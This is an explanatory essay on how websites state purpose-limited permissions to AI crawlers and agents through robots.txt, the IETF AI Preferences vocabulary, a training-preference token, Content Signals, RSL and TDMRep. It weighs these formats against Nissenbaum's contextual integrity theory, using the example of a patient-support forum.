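# Should AI agents honor purpose-limited permissions in machine-readable files?

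## What a purpose-limited permission is and how an AI agent meets one

A purpose-limited permission allows someone to use something for some purposes but not others. For example, a patient lets her clinic send test results to a surgeon so that he can treat her. The clinic breaks the terms of her permission if it also sends the results to a company that sells supplements. The surgeon is allowed to see the results, but he breaks the terms too if he uses them to choose who gets a mailing about his private practice. A list of people who may open the file would not prevent this, because the permission also limits what they do with it.

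Websites now give machines this kind of permission. A newspaper may want a search engine to index its articles but not want an AI company to train on them, that is, use them to change a model's learned parameters. It can express that preference in a signal, a statement that software can read. The older signals were developed for crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk for a search index or a dataset. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a particular person, now read the same pages, and people disagree about which signals apply to an agent and when it should obey them.

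### Purpose limitation in data protection law

Lawyers call the idea purpose limitation. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process the data further in a way incompatible with those purposes. A new use can therefore differ from the original purpose as long as it is compatible with it. A hospital that collected addresses for appointment letters could probably use them to tell patients that a ward has moved, but it probably could not sell them to a gym.

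The article also settles some cases in advance. Archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics do not count as incompatible, provided the organization has the safeguards that another article demands. For most other new purposes, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects an organization either to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or to get specific consent. And the organization in charge of the data must be able to demonstrate that it has complied. (The regulation is under revision: EU governments agreed their negotiating position on a package of amendments in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.)

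A preference in a website's file is looser and can apply to any content, from recipes to medical histories. The site writes it alone, often for readers it has never dealt with, and the file by itself doesn't require anyone to show later how they used the page.

### How robots.txt works

Robots.txt, the best-known of these files, originally had nothing to do with purposes. Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that the webmaster Martijn Koster came up with it in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his site. Search engines adopted it, and it worked as an informal convention for more than twenty years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the rules as a proposed standard, *RFC 9309*, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues.

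The file sits at a fixed address, /robots.txt, at the top level of a site. It consists of groups. A group opens with one or more User-agent lines, each of which names a crawler, and continues with Allow and Disallow lines, each of which gives a path on the site. An imaginary newspaper might publish this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
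Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/1994/
```

A crawler looks for its own name, ignoring capitalization. If several groups name it, it combines their rules. If no group names it, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if the file has no such group either, no rules apply to it. People make mistakes with these rules. The newspaper presumably wanted to keep every crawler away from its drafts, but OAI-SearchBot may fetch them because it has its own group, which does not mention /drafts/, and so the asterisk group does not apply to it.

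If several rules in a group match a path, the crawler follows the rule with the longest path. Suppose GPTBot wants /press/logo.html. Both "Disallow: /" and "Allow: /press/" match, since every path begins with a slash. GPTBot may fetch the page because "/press/" is seven bytes long and "/" is only one. If an Allow and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow the Allow. If no rule in the group matches, it may fetch the page.

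A missing file has the same effect. If the server answers a request for robots.txt with an error in the 400s, such as "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the error is in the 500s, which points to a fault in the server, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the fault lasts a long time (the standard's example is 30 days), the crawler may proceed as though there were no file.

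Nothing enforces these rules, and a server will send a page to a crawler that has never read the file. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization." They tell site owners who need real protection to use something like a password, and warn that listing a private path in robots.txt makes its location public. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, observe that the big search crawlers have nonetheless followed the rules consistently, while scrapers trying to gather as much data as they can often ignore them.

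### Client names as a stand-in for purposes

No line in the newspaper's file mentions search or training. The format has fields for a client's name and a path, but none for what the client will do with the page. To read the file as "search yes, training no", someone has to know already that GPTBot gathers training material for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that OAI-SearchBot serves ChatGPT's search features. The standard recommends that a crawler's identification string describe its purpose, for instance by linking to an explanatory page. That helps site owners find out what a crawler is for, but they still have to write their rules using names and paths.

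AI companies have worked around this by using a separately named client for each purpose. OpenAI treats the settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot as independent, so a site can refuse one and admit the other. Another OpenAI client, OAI-AdsBot, checks pages submitted as advertisements. Anthropic uses ClaudeBot to collect possible training data, Claude-SearchBot to improve search results and Claude-User to fetch pages when somebody asks Claude a question. Perplexity, an AI search company, has PerplexityBot for search and Perplexity-User for its assistant, according to the *Bot reference* from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites.

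Google-Extended is the extreme case of this workaround, because no crawler has that name. Google fetches pages with its existing crawlers, and publishers use rules addressed to Google-Extended to control whether their sites help improve Google's Gemini products. The User-agent line, which was meant to name programs, has become a way to state a purpose.

The arrangement depends on each operator using each crawler name only for its stated purpose, which a site can do little to check. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl once and use the results for both training and search, so the name in the site's log no longer shows how a page was used. A site must also know the crawlers' names. If a new company sends a training crawler that the newspaper has never heard of, the crawler falls under the asterisk group and may take everything except the drafts. The newspaper could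 close the asterisk group, but that would also turn away new search engines and web archives.

Blocking even a well-known crawler by name can have effects a site's owner would not expect. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) points out that a site that blocks Google's main crawler, Googlebot, also blocks the search engine Brave, which Anthropic's Claude uses for web search. A publisher that blocks Googlebot over a dispute with Google might therefore disappear from Claude's answers too. Newer signals, including a "no AI training" preference that Anthropic began to recognize on October 30, 2026, let a site specify a purpose instead of a crawler.

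### Crawlers, fetchers and browser agents

Three kinds of client now visit websites on behalf of AI products, and robots.txt fits them unequally well.

A crawler, such as GPTBot or Googlebot, fetches many pages on its operator's schedule and identifies itself by a published name. Nobody is waiting for the particular page it fetches. Google states that its common crawlers always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically.

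A user-triggered fetcher gets a page in response to a person's request to an assistant. ChatGPT-User, for example, may visit a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, and Google-NotebookLM fetches the URLs that people give NotebookLM as sources. The same robots.txt rule can have different results for these fetchers because companies treat it differently. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a user requested the fetch. OpenAI says that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, for the same reason. Anthropic says that sites can block Claude-User in robots.txt and that it will then not retrieve their pages for a user's query.

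A browser agent uses a website much as a person does, by clicking, typing and submitting forms. Google uses the name Google-Agent for agents on its servers that navigate the web and act at a user's request, such as Project Mariner. It lists Google-Agent as a user-triggered fetcher, although the agent can do much more than fetch pages. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude-Agent, browses for Claude Duet and other products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes Duet as an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. A research preview opened on October 21, 2026.

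It is unclear whether RFC 9309 applies to browser agents, which are automated browsers. The standard addresses crawlers, which it defines as automated clients, and its example of an ordinary client is a browser that displays a page.

Rules in robots.txt can also be hard to apply in practice, because they identify agents by name and a browser agent may not give its name in the usual place. In August 2025, the developer Simon Willison examined requests from ChatGPT's agent and found that its browser identified itself as ordinary Chrome. A separate header with a cryptographic signature linked the requests to ChatGPT, but a site would have to know to look for it. Other agents are even harder to spot. In a test in *FP-Agent* (2026), Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of seven browsing agents. The paper's own method caught all seven, largely because agents type, scroll and move the mouse differently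 from people and from one another.

Browser agents can also open pages that crawlers can't, because they can use their user's logins. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) notes that they may have access to the passwords, email, calendars and financial accounts in a user's browser. This access depends on the product, though. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a browser for Claude that doesn't include the user's own tabs and logins.

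### Three requests to a patient-support forum

Suppose a support forum for people with a chronic illness lets anyone read its threads without an account. Members write, mostly under nicknames, about side effects, insurers and what the illness has done to their marriages. The forum's operator publishes a file that allows search, refuses AI training and covers no other use. The file names these two purposes explicitly, using one of the newer signals, so nobody has to infer them from a list of crawlers. The operator is the declaring party, meaning whoever states the preference, but did not write the posts and is not their subject.

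A woman whose doctor has just put her on a new drug asks her AI agent for three things.

(a) She wants the agent to find a thread about the drug's side effects and give her the link. That sounds like search, which the operator allows. But the operator may have been thinking of search engines, which index the forum and send it many visitors, while this agent may have to read a dozen threads to find one for her.

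(b) She wants a summary of one long thread. The agent would be grounding its answer, which means retrieving content when she asks and basing the reply on it. The file has no rule about this use. Under robots.txt, a crawler may fetch a path that no rule covers, but it doesn't follow that an agent may use content in a way that no rule covers. The operator may not mind this use, or may never have thought of it.

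(c) She wants the agent to collect every post on the forum so that she can fine-tune a small model (train an existing model further) to answer questions about living with the illness. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it is AI training in the ordinary sense. But she is one patient with a laptop, and the operator may have had large companies in mind. The agent's part would be to copy pages that she could open herself, one by one.

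There are three main positions on what the agent should do. The first is that it should honor the stated purpose, because people share information on certain terms, and those terms still apply wherever the information goes. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea into the theory of contextual integrity. The second is that the agent acts in its user's place, as a browser does, and may read whatever the user may read. The third is that a site's preference deserves weight but can be outweighed by more important purposes, such as medical research or access for disabled readers.

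## How websites state permitted purposes in machine-readable files

The operator of the patient forum wants to allow search, refuse AI training and state no preference about anything else. Several groups have designed formats for stating such policies. Each format expresses the operator's policy differently, because the formats define "search" and "training" differently and some have no simple way to mention search.

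### The IETF's AI Preferences vocabulary

The IETF, which standardized robots.txt, has had a working group called AI Preferences on the problem for nearly two years. The group grew partly out of the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to following machine-readable preferences (Cooper, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, 2026). It is writing two documents. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the purposes that a site can mention, and a companion draft explains how to attach a preference to a page. Version 08 of the vocabulary, from September 2026, is a working document with a note that its contents do not reflect a consensus of the group.

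The vocabulary has three categories: AI Training, Search and AI Use. AI Training means "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model", where an asset is any digital file or stream of data. A generative model is one used, or made available, to produce synthetic text, images or other content. The definition excludes models that only classify, rank or score things, even if they output explanations of their results.

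Because of this limit, the forum operator's refusal of AI Training wouldn't apply if a drug-safety agency used the threads to train a model that only flags posts mentioning an unreported side effect. The refusal does apply to the woman who wants to fine-tune a small model to answer questions about the illness, since Keller and Thomson make no exception for small models or private individuals.

The definition of Search is longer, because search engines do many things with a page. It covers applications whose primary purpose is to select pages and send users to them. Every result must link to where the page came from, and any excerpt must help users judge whether the result is relevant. An engine may translate a result or read it aloud, but it may not summarize it. A list of ten links with two lines of text under each therefore counts as Search, but an AI-written paragraph above the list does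 not.

When Search overlaps with another category, the preference about Search takes precedence. A site that allows Search also allows the processing inside a search engine, including training AI models, even if it refuses AI Training. This applies only if the search company uses those models and their outputs solely for search of the kind just described. For example, the company could train a ranking model on the forum's posts, but it could not put that model into a chatbot.

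AI Use is roughly what happens when a chatbot reads a page to answer a question. It means giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user provided the content directly. Its definition is the least settled of the three. According to Cooper, the group has nearly agreed on what training means and, after a longer and more heated discussion, has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. It is still arguing about how to define uses that happen after training.

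### How software reads a preference

The companion draft, by Illyes and Thomson (2026), *AI Preference Attachment*, offers two places for the statement. A server can send it in a header called Content-Usage along with each page, or the operator can add a Content-Usage line to robots.txt. The forum's line would look like this:

```
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

Software that receives the line first parses everything after the colon as a dictionary, a list of labels with values. Here "search" has the value y and "train-ai" has the value n. The software then checks each category in the vocabulary. For AI Training, it looks up "train-ai", finds n and records "disallowed". For AI Use, it looks up "ai-use", finds no such label and records "unknown". For Search, it finds y and records "allowed".

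In Keller and Thomson's draft, "unknown" is a separate result, and they take no position on what a company should do with it. Companies could treat it as either a yes or a no and still follow the draft.

The same result appears when an operator makes a mistake. The table shows what happens to the forum's policy after a few small slips.

| What the operator writes | AI Training | AI Use | Search |
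|---|---|---|---|
| `search=y, train-ai=n` | disallowed | unknown | allowed |
| `search=y, train-ai=no` | unknown | unknown | allowed |
| `search=y, ai-train=n` | unknown | unknown | allowed |
| `search=y, Train-AI=n` | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| `search=y, train-ai=n, train-ai=y` | allowed | unknown | allowed |

The value "no" has no effect because the software accepts only y and n. The label "ai-train" has no effect because the vocabulary doesn't contain it, and software must ignore labels it doesn't know. This rule lets the IETF add categories later without breaking older programs. A capital letter in a label makes the whole line fail to parse, so the operator loses the permission for search along with the refusal of training. If a label appears twice, only its last value counts.

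Keller and Thomson give a stranger example: `train-ai=y, train-ai, search=n, search="n"`. The last "train-ai" has no value, which the format treats as the logical value "true". The last "search" value is in quotation marks, which makes it text rather than the bare `n` that the software recognizes. Both preferences are therefore read as unknown. The software does not treat a wrong value as an error, so the operator might believe for years that the forum had refused AI training.

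Several statements can apply to the same page. For example, the forum's robots.txt may allow search, while the header on one thread contains `search=n` because the member who started it asked the operator to keep it out of search engines. Unless a company has another way to resolve the conflict, a use is "disallowed" if any statement disallows it, "allowed" if at least one statement allows it and none disallows it, and "unknown" otherwise. Under this rule, a y in one statement cannot override an n in another, although a later y can override an earlier n within one line.

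This rule lets other people tighten the operator's policy but not loosen it. If a member wants her posts to help train a medical model and finds a way to attach `train-ai=y` to them, the operator's refusal still applies. A company also can't tell whose wishes the refusal reflects, because a preference in robots.txt shows only that the server sent it. The operator may have polled the members, or may hope to sell their posts to an AI company later. A specific agreement can change the outcome, though. If the operator signs a contract that lets a university train on the forum, Keller and Thomson expect the contract to apply despite the file.

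The group has also not decided whether training preferences should be passed on with a trained model. Under the proposed text, complying with those preferences would include giving whoever receives the model either the preferences or an account of which uses are consistent with them. The vocabulary only describes preferences, and its editors let each recipient of a preference decide whether to follow it.

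### The training token of October 2026

The Content-Usage line has a practical weakness, which is that existing software doesn't know it. Google's robots.txt parser, for one, drops lines it doesn't recognize, as Sasson notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026). On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a proposal that gets around this. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the grammar of robots.txt exactly as it is and puts the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go:

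```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This name, which Kelley calls a policy token, doesn't belong to any crawler. A company checks the group under that name to see whether it may train on a page. The usual longest-path rule applies, so this site allows training on its press kit but not on anything else. The groups that name crawlers still determine whether a crawler may fetch a page. For example, Googlebot could fetch a news story for search, but Google would then have to keep the story out of its training data.

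Google-Extended already works this way for one company. The new token does the same for every company that chooses to read it, and it uses the IETF vocabulary's definition of training. Cooper thinks its main advantage is that many existing crawlers could start reading it soon. Site owners would no longer have to keep adding names to a list of training crawlers, and companies they had never heard of could also find their preference.

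The asterisk group, the fallback for crawlers that the file doesn't name, never substitutes for the token. So a site that bars all crawlers from every page has not stated a preference about training in Kelley's sense, and neither has the newspaper that blocked GPTBot. Sasson advises site owners to add the new group now, because no rule already in their files counts as a shared training preference.

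A plausible reason for this design is that people write asterisk rules for many purposes, such as keeping crawlers from loading endless calendar pages, and a company could easily misread such a rule as an opinion about AI. But the design also means that every existing site starts out with no stated preference about AI, even if its owner has spent years blocking AI crawlers.

Kelley's proposal is a draft with no official status. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 a year. The two documents described earlier are further along because the working group has adopted them. Even so, Cooper thinks the token could become the usual way to refuse training whatever the IETF decides, because the largest companies plan to support it.

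### What the companies promised

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced on October 30 that they would support the preference, but their schedules differ. Microsoft will apply it as it crawls pages, starting February 1, 2027. Google's announcement gives the date as 2027 and its crawler documentation gives "early 2027", as Rijo reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to implement the signal "in the coming months". Kelley wrote to the working group that Anthropic had started implementing support, but did not say when it would be live. Meta has made no commitment.

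The companies' promises also differ slightly. OpenAI describes the signal as a preference about "foundational generative AI training", a phrase that isn't in the IETF vocabulary. Read strictly, the phrase might exclude some fine-tuning, which the IETF definition includes. OpenAI has said it will publish details when it implements the signal and that its existing crawler controls will stay in force, so a site that blocks GPTBot doesn't have to change anything to keep it out.

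Google plans to apply the token more broadly than its name suggests, treating a refusal as though the site had blocked Google-Extended. That older name covers both the training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's AI platform for developers, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. A newspaper that uses the token to refuse training would therefore also stop being a source for Gemini's answers, and might lose readers it wanted to keep.

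Phillips writes in *One Signal, Three Decisions* (2026) that a publisher can avoid this by giving Google-Extended explicit rules of its own. But Google-Extended governs both training and grounding, so a publisher may not be able to restore grounding without also permitting training. The token does not affect ordinary Google Search or control the AI features inside it. Google began testing a separate switch for those features in June 2026, after the UK's competition regulator ordered it to give publishers more control.

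Microsoft does more to separate these purposes. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, lists separate settings for training and grounding, so a publisher can keep its articles out of model training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite them. A third setting, limited grounding, allows Microsoft's own AI products to use the content but excludes the grounding service Microsoft provides to other companies. None of these settings changes a site's ranking in ordinary Bing results, but a site that refuses grounding may become less visible in AI products.

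NoArchive and NoCache are older instructions, written into individual pages, that tell search engines not to offer stored copies. Microsoft has also treated them as limits on AI use, but it will soon stop. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the date as February 1, 2027. But in the timeline that Schwartz took from Microsoft's announcement, Microsoft starts to follow the new preferences on February 1, and publishers have until March 1 to replace the old instructions. Rijo and Sasson also give March 1. Some of the affected sites can use temporary grounding controls from December 15, 2026 until September 30, 2027. Publishers that neither replace the old instructions nor use the temporary controls will lose their refusal in March, even if their pages haven't changed.

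Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, objects that the four companies endorsed a draft of the token before the IETF had reviewed it. He called this "the antithesis" of the standards process, Abu-Fadel reports. He also objects to the default because, as he reads the proposal, a site that has not added the group has permitted training. The IETF vocabulary instead records such a site's preference as unknown and leaves the next step open. The default probably matters more than the process, since most owners of small websites will never hear of the token and their sites will be subject to the default.

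Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the token "window dressing". He pointed out that the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This is a serious gap, because a company that gets the forum's threads from an archive may never look at the site's robots.txt, where the token sits. A Content-Usage header would do slightly better, because an archive that stores headers with the pages keeps the preference with each copy. Bannister did grant that the token has some value as one more control.

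Cooper is more troubled that the proposal leaves out a token for search. The vocabulary already defined search, and Google and Microsoft, which together account for almost the entire search market, could have supported a matching token. Any site could then have allowed search and refused training in a few lines.

### Content Signals, Really Simple Licensing and TDMRep

Cloudflare's Content Signals format, introduced in September 2025, does cover both purposes. Cloudflare proposed the definitions to the IETF the following month in *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025), a draft that expired in April 2026. The draft defines three labels. "Search" means building an index and providing results, without AI-generated summaries. "Ai-input" means feeding content into a model for grounding, or otherwise taking it in real time for AI search answers. "Ai-train" means training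 or fine-tuning AI models.

These definitions are shorter than the IETF's but broader in two ways. First, ai-train applies to all AI models, so the forum's operator could use it to refuse the drug-safety agency's classifier, which falls outside the IETF's definition of AI Training. Second, ai-input explicitly covers grounding, with no exception for content that the user provided. However, Tremante and Romm don't explain whether a search engine may train its own ranking model on a site that allows search but refuses ai-train, a question that Keller and Thomson answer.

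Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a website attach conditions, such as payment, to the uses it permits. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other web companies backed it when it launched in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed that December. A site adds a line to robots.txt that links to a license written in XML, a common format for structured documents. Like the other formats, the license can permit or prohibit uses such as search and AI training. It can also state what a company must do in return, such as pay for each page it crawls, pay each time a model uses the content in an answer, or credit the source.

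An RSL license can also set different terms for different types of user, such as commercial, non-commercial, educational and personal, and for particular countries. The forum's operator could use it to refuse training by companies but permit it for private individuals, which would allow the woman's third request. None of the simpler formats can make that distinction. But a client has to fetch and interpret a second document, and it may have to arrange a payment before it can do anything.

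EU copyright law lets rights holders reserve the right to text and data mining (TDM) of their works. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, designed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) so that rights holders could do this in a form software can read. Its main value, tdm-reservation, is 1 if the rights holder reserves the right and 0 if not. A site can put this value in a file at a fixed address, in an HTTP header or in the page itself.

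Setting the value to 1 therefore exercises a particular legal right, whereas the other formats begin with a list of purposes. The law defines mining broadly, as automated analysis of text or data to generate information, so the value alone can't separate one kind of analysis from another. It covers chatbot training, the agency's classifier, and arguably some of what a search engine does. A rights holder who wants to be more precise can link to a policy with contact details and conditions, such as free mining for researchers and a fee for everyone else.

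### The forum's policy in three formats

With the IETF's Content-Usage line, the operator's robots.txt would read:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

With the policy token:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

And with Content Signals:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The version with the token matches the operator's wishes least closely. It lets the operator refuse training but not say anything about search. The first group lets every crawler fetch the pages, which is enough for a search engine, but it doesn't specify what a crawler may do with them. Google would also stop using the threads to ground Gemini's answers, although the operator meant to leave that open.

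The other two versions match the policy on paper, and they look so similar that they are easy to confuse. The IETF's label is "train-ai", with the values y and n, while Cloudflare's is "ai-train", with yes and no. An operator who copied Cloudflare's settings into a Content-Usage line would produce `search=yes, ai-train=no`. Software that follows the IETF draft would read this line as unknown in all three categories.

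The operator could also publish all three in one file, since parsers should skip lines they don't support. This is probably the sensible choice for a small forum. But the definitions would still differ, so the drug-safety agency would find a refusal in the Content-Signal line but not in the other two.

### An agent that reads a page for its user

The woman's request for a custom model is the easiest to classify. Fine-tuning a model that answers questions counts as AI Training under the IETF vocabulary and as ai-train under Content Signals, and the operator has refused both.

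Her request for a summary of a thread is much harder, because the IETF's answer depends on how the text reaches the model. If she pastes the thread into the chat, she has provided it directly, so AI Use doesn't apply. Search and AI Training don't apply either, so the operator has no category for stating a preference about her summary. If the agent finds the thread by itself, AI Use applies, but the forum's preference is unknown because the operator didn't mention that category. Keller and Thomson list as an open issue whether a user who gives the agent a link to a page has provided it "directly".

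The draft therefore has no settled category for a common task, in which an agent opens a page its user pointed to and reports what is there. The working group could decide either way whether a link counts as direct. If it does, a site can't use the vocabulary to object when assistants summarize its pages for people who supply the address. If it doesn't, the woman could avoid a refusal of AI Use by pasting the text herself, although the model would read the same words and write the same summary. The draft doesn't specifically mention a browser agent that reads a page its user already has open, but how it applies there probably depends on the same decision.

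Even her request for a link to a thread about side effects may not count as Search. The definition in version 08 depends on the application's primary purpose, and an agent that also writes email and books appointments is not primarily a search tool. An earlier version, which Tremante and Romm reproduce, allowed for applications with several purposes and included the parts that direct users to a page. Under that wording, finding the thread and giving her the link would have counted as Search, whatever else the agent could do. Under the current wording, an agent that reads a dozen threads to pick the right one may be engaged in AI Use, which the operator's permission for search wouldn't cover.

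If the woman asked the agent to join the forum and post a question for her, none of these categories would apply, because they all concern the use of content, not actions on a site. A separate proposal, agent-permissions.json, covers such actions.

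## The case for honoring the stated purpose

An agent can learn from the forum's file what the operator wants, but it still needs a reason to comply. The best-developed reason comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Applied to the forum, the argument is that members shared their stories on certain terms, the operator's file is evidence of those terms, and an agent that ignores the file helps break them.

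### The five parameters and the test for a breach

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that each social setting has its own norms about information, and that people who gather information or pass it on must respect them. This account was meant to explain why many people dislike shopper cards and closed-circuit cameras in public places. Some leading theories of privacy had trouble explaining that dislike, since anyone nearby can see the shopper anyway. Some norms cover what people reveal in a setting. For example, a patient tells her doctor about her physical condition but not about her salary (Zimmer, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, 2005). Other norms cover where the information may go afterwards.

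In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum describes these norms with five parameters. When the clinic sends test results to the surgeon, the clinic is the sender, the surgeon is the recipient, the patient is the subject, and the test results are the information type. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, in this case the patient's consent. Other transmission principles include confidentiality, a legal duty to disclose, a sale, and reciprocity, where information flows both ways.

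In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that anyone who judges a flow of information has to specify five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. Her example is a video camera in a public place. People on a street can usually see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through the camera. The flow is therefore no longer reciprocal, even if, as the camera's defenders argue, any passer-by could see the same people.

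To test a new practice, Nissenbaum compares it with existing norms. If the practice changes the people involved, the information type or the transmission principle, it is a prima facie violation, wrong unless someone can justify it. She acknowledges that this step alone would condemn nearly every new use of information, so she adds a second, which compares the new practice with the old norm on its merits. This comparison covers the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as autonomy and fairness, and the purposes of the context itself.

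The distinctive part of Nissenbaum's account is its appeal to the purposes of the context. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, even if a patient would rather they didn't. Nissenbaum accepts this exception to confidentiality because preventing disease is part of what healthcare is for. A benefit to other people would not be enough for her. An employer would also benefit from seeing job applicants' medical records, but patients who feared this might lie to their doctors or stay away, and their health and other people's would suffer.

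Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) note in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that researchers in human-computer interaction mostly use the theory to identify which information flows people find appropriate, and rarely take the second step of evaluating those flows. An agent that had to do this evaluation would have few worked examples to follow.

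### Where a purpose fits

The theory's five parameters don't include the purpose of a use, which is awkward for anyone who wants the theory to support purpose-limited permissions. The surgeon who misuses test results for his mailing list already has them, so no information reaches anyone new.

One solution is to write the purpose into the transmission principle, so that the surgeon may have the results on condition that he uses them for treatment. Another is to add purpose as a sixth parameter. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who has worked with Nissenbaum, urged her to do this, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". She was thinking of company takeovers. Norms might forbid one company to send its customers' data to another, but the second company could get the data by buying the first. A limit on use would still apply after the sale. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and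 Nissenbaum, 2025) lists the purposes for which people use information among the things the theory takes into account.

The purpose of a use, such as training a model, is easy to confuse with the purpose of a context. The patient forum is a context, and its purpose is to help people live with an illness. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) includes purposes of this second kind in its formal definition of a context. An agent needs to know the purpose of the use to tell whether the operator has refused that use, and the purpose of the forum to tell whether the refusal makes sense.

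### A norm written in logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, turned parts of the theory into formal logic so that software could check flows against norms. Positive norms permit a flow and negative norms restrict it. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, give their basic forms:

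```
positive norm:   θ ∧ ψ
negative norm:   θ ⊃ ψ
```

Here θ describes a flow by the roles of its sender, recipient and subject, and the contents of its message. ψ is a condition on what has happened before or must happen later, such as "the patient has consented" or "the recipient will keep this confidential". The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊃ means "if … then". A flow satisfies a positive norm if it fits the description and meets the condition. A flow that doesn't fit the description of a negative norm satisfies that norm automatically. To be acceptable, a flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm.

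Robots.txt lets a crawler fetch any path that no rule covers, but in the logic a flow that satisfies no positive norm fails, even if nobody has forbidden it. Under Nissenbaum's own, more lenient wording, a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms or at least does not contravene them. The two versions can therefore give different results for a use that nobody has thought about yet, and AI agents produce many such uses.

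The 2006 logic also had no way to mention purposes. DeYoung and colleagues needed one to formalize HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, because it lets a clinic disclose records for treatment, payment or its own operations. They added purposes and arranged them in a hierarchy, so that giving a blood test counts as a kind of treatment. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, use a version of this logic to write out a simplified health privacy rule. In plainer notation, without the time stamps, it reads:

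```
Sends(A, B, M) ∧ About(M, Q)  ⊃
     ¬HealthInfo(M)
   ∨ ( DoctorOf(B, Q) ∧ Purpose(M, treatment) )
   ∨ ConsentedEarlier(Q, A, B, M)
```

Suppose A sends B a message M with information about a person Q. At least one of the last three lines must be true, since ∨ means "or": M contains no protected health information (¬ means "not"), B is Q's doctor and M is for treatment, or Q agreed beforehand that A could send M to B.

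The clinic obeys this rule when it sends the results to the surgeon so that he can operate. It breaks the rule when it sends them to the supplement company, which is not the patient's doctor and doesn't have her consent. It also breaks the rule if it sends them to the surgeon for his mailing list, because although he is her doctor, the purpose isn't treatment.

Software can look up who a patient's doctor is, but not why somebody sent a message. Datta and colleagues' program marks the purpose as "unknown", checks everything else and leaves the purpose for an expert human auditor to judge.

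The forum operator's refusal of training would be a negative norm with a condition about the future. If the forum sends members' posts to an automated client, the client must never train a generative model on them. The server can't check this condition when it sends the page, so the members depend on what the client does afterwards.

### Conditions on a public page

Anyone can read the forum members' posts without an account, but in *Privacy in Context* Nissenbaum insists that "public" does not mean "up for grabs". She built her theory largely to answer the argument that people give up any say in what happens to information once it is public.

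Court records are one of her examples. People once had to go to a courthouse to read them on paper, but many are now online. The records were already public, but putting them online changed who is likely to read them and how much effort it takes. The social research textbook *Bit by Bit* gives another example in its section *6.6.3 Privacy*. In the United States, anyone can find out who voted and who didn't, but many people feel that something is wrong when a researcher publishes this information in a newspaper to see whether pride or shame affects turnout.

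The same comparison works for the woman's three requests to the forum. Each time, the senders are members writing about themselves, and often about husbands and doctors who never posted anything, but the other parameters change.

| Flow | Recipient | Information | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor reads the forum | patients, relatives and strangers | a thread at a time | reading for support or advice |
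| Link to a thread | the woman, with her agent's provider in between | a link, after the agent has read a dozen threads | search, which the operator allows |
| Summary of a thread | the woman, with her agent's provider in between | the main points of one thread | the operator has stated no preference |
| Custom model | the woman and anyone she lets use the model | every post on the forum | training, which the operator refuses |

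The link changes the least, because she ends up reading the forum like anyone else who searched for it. But the company that runs her agent is a new recipient, and it matters whether the company keeps the dozen threads the agent read along the way.

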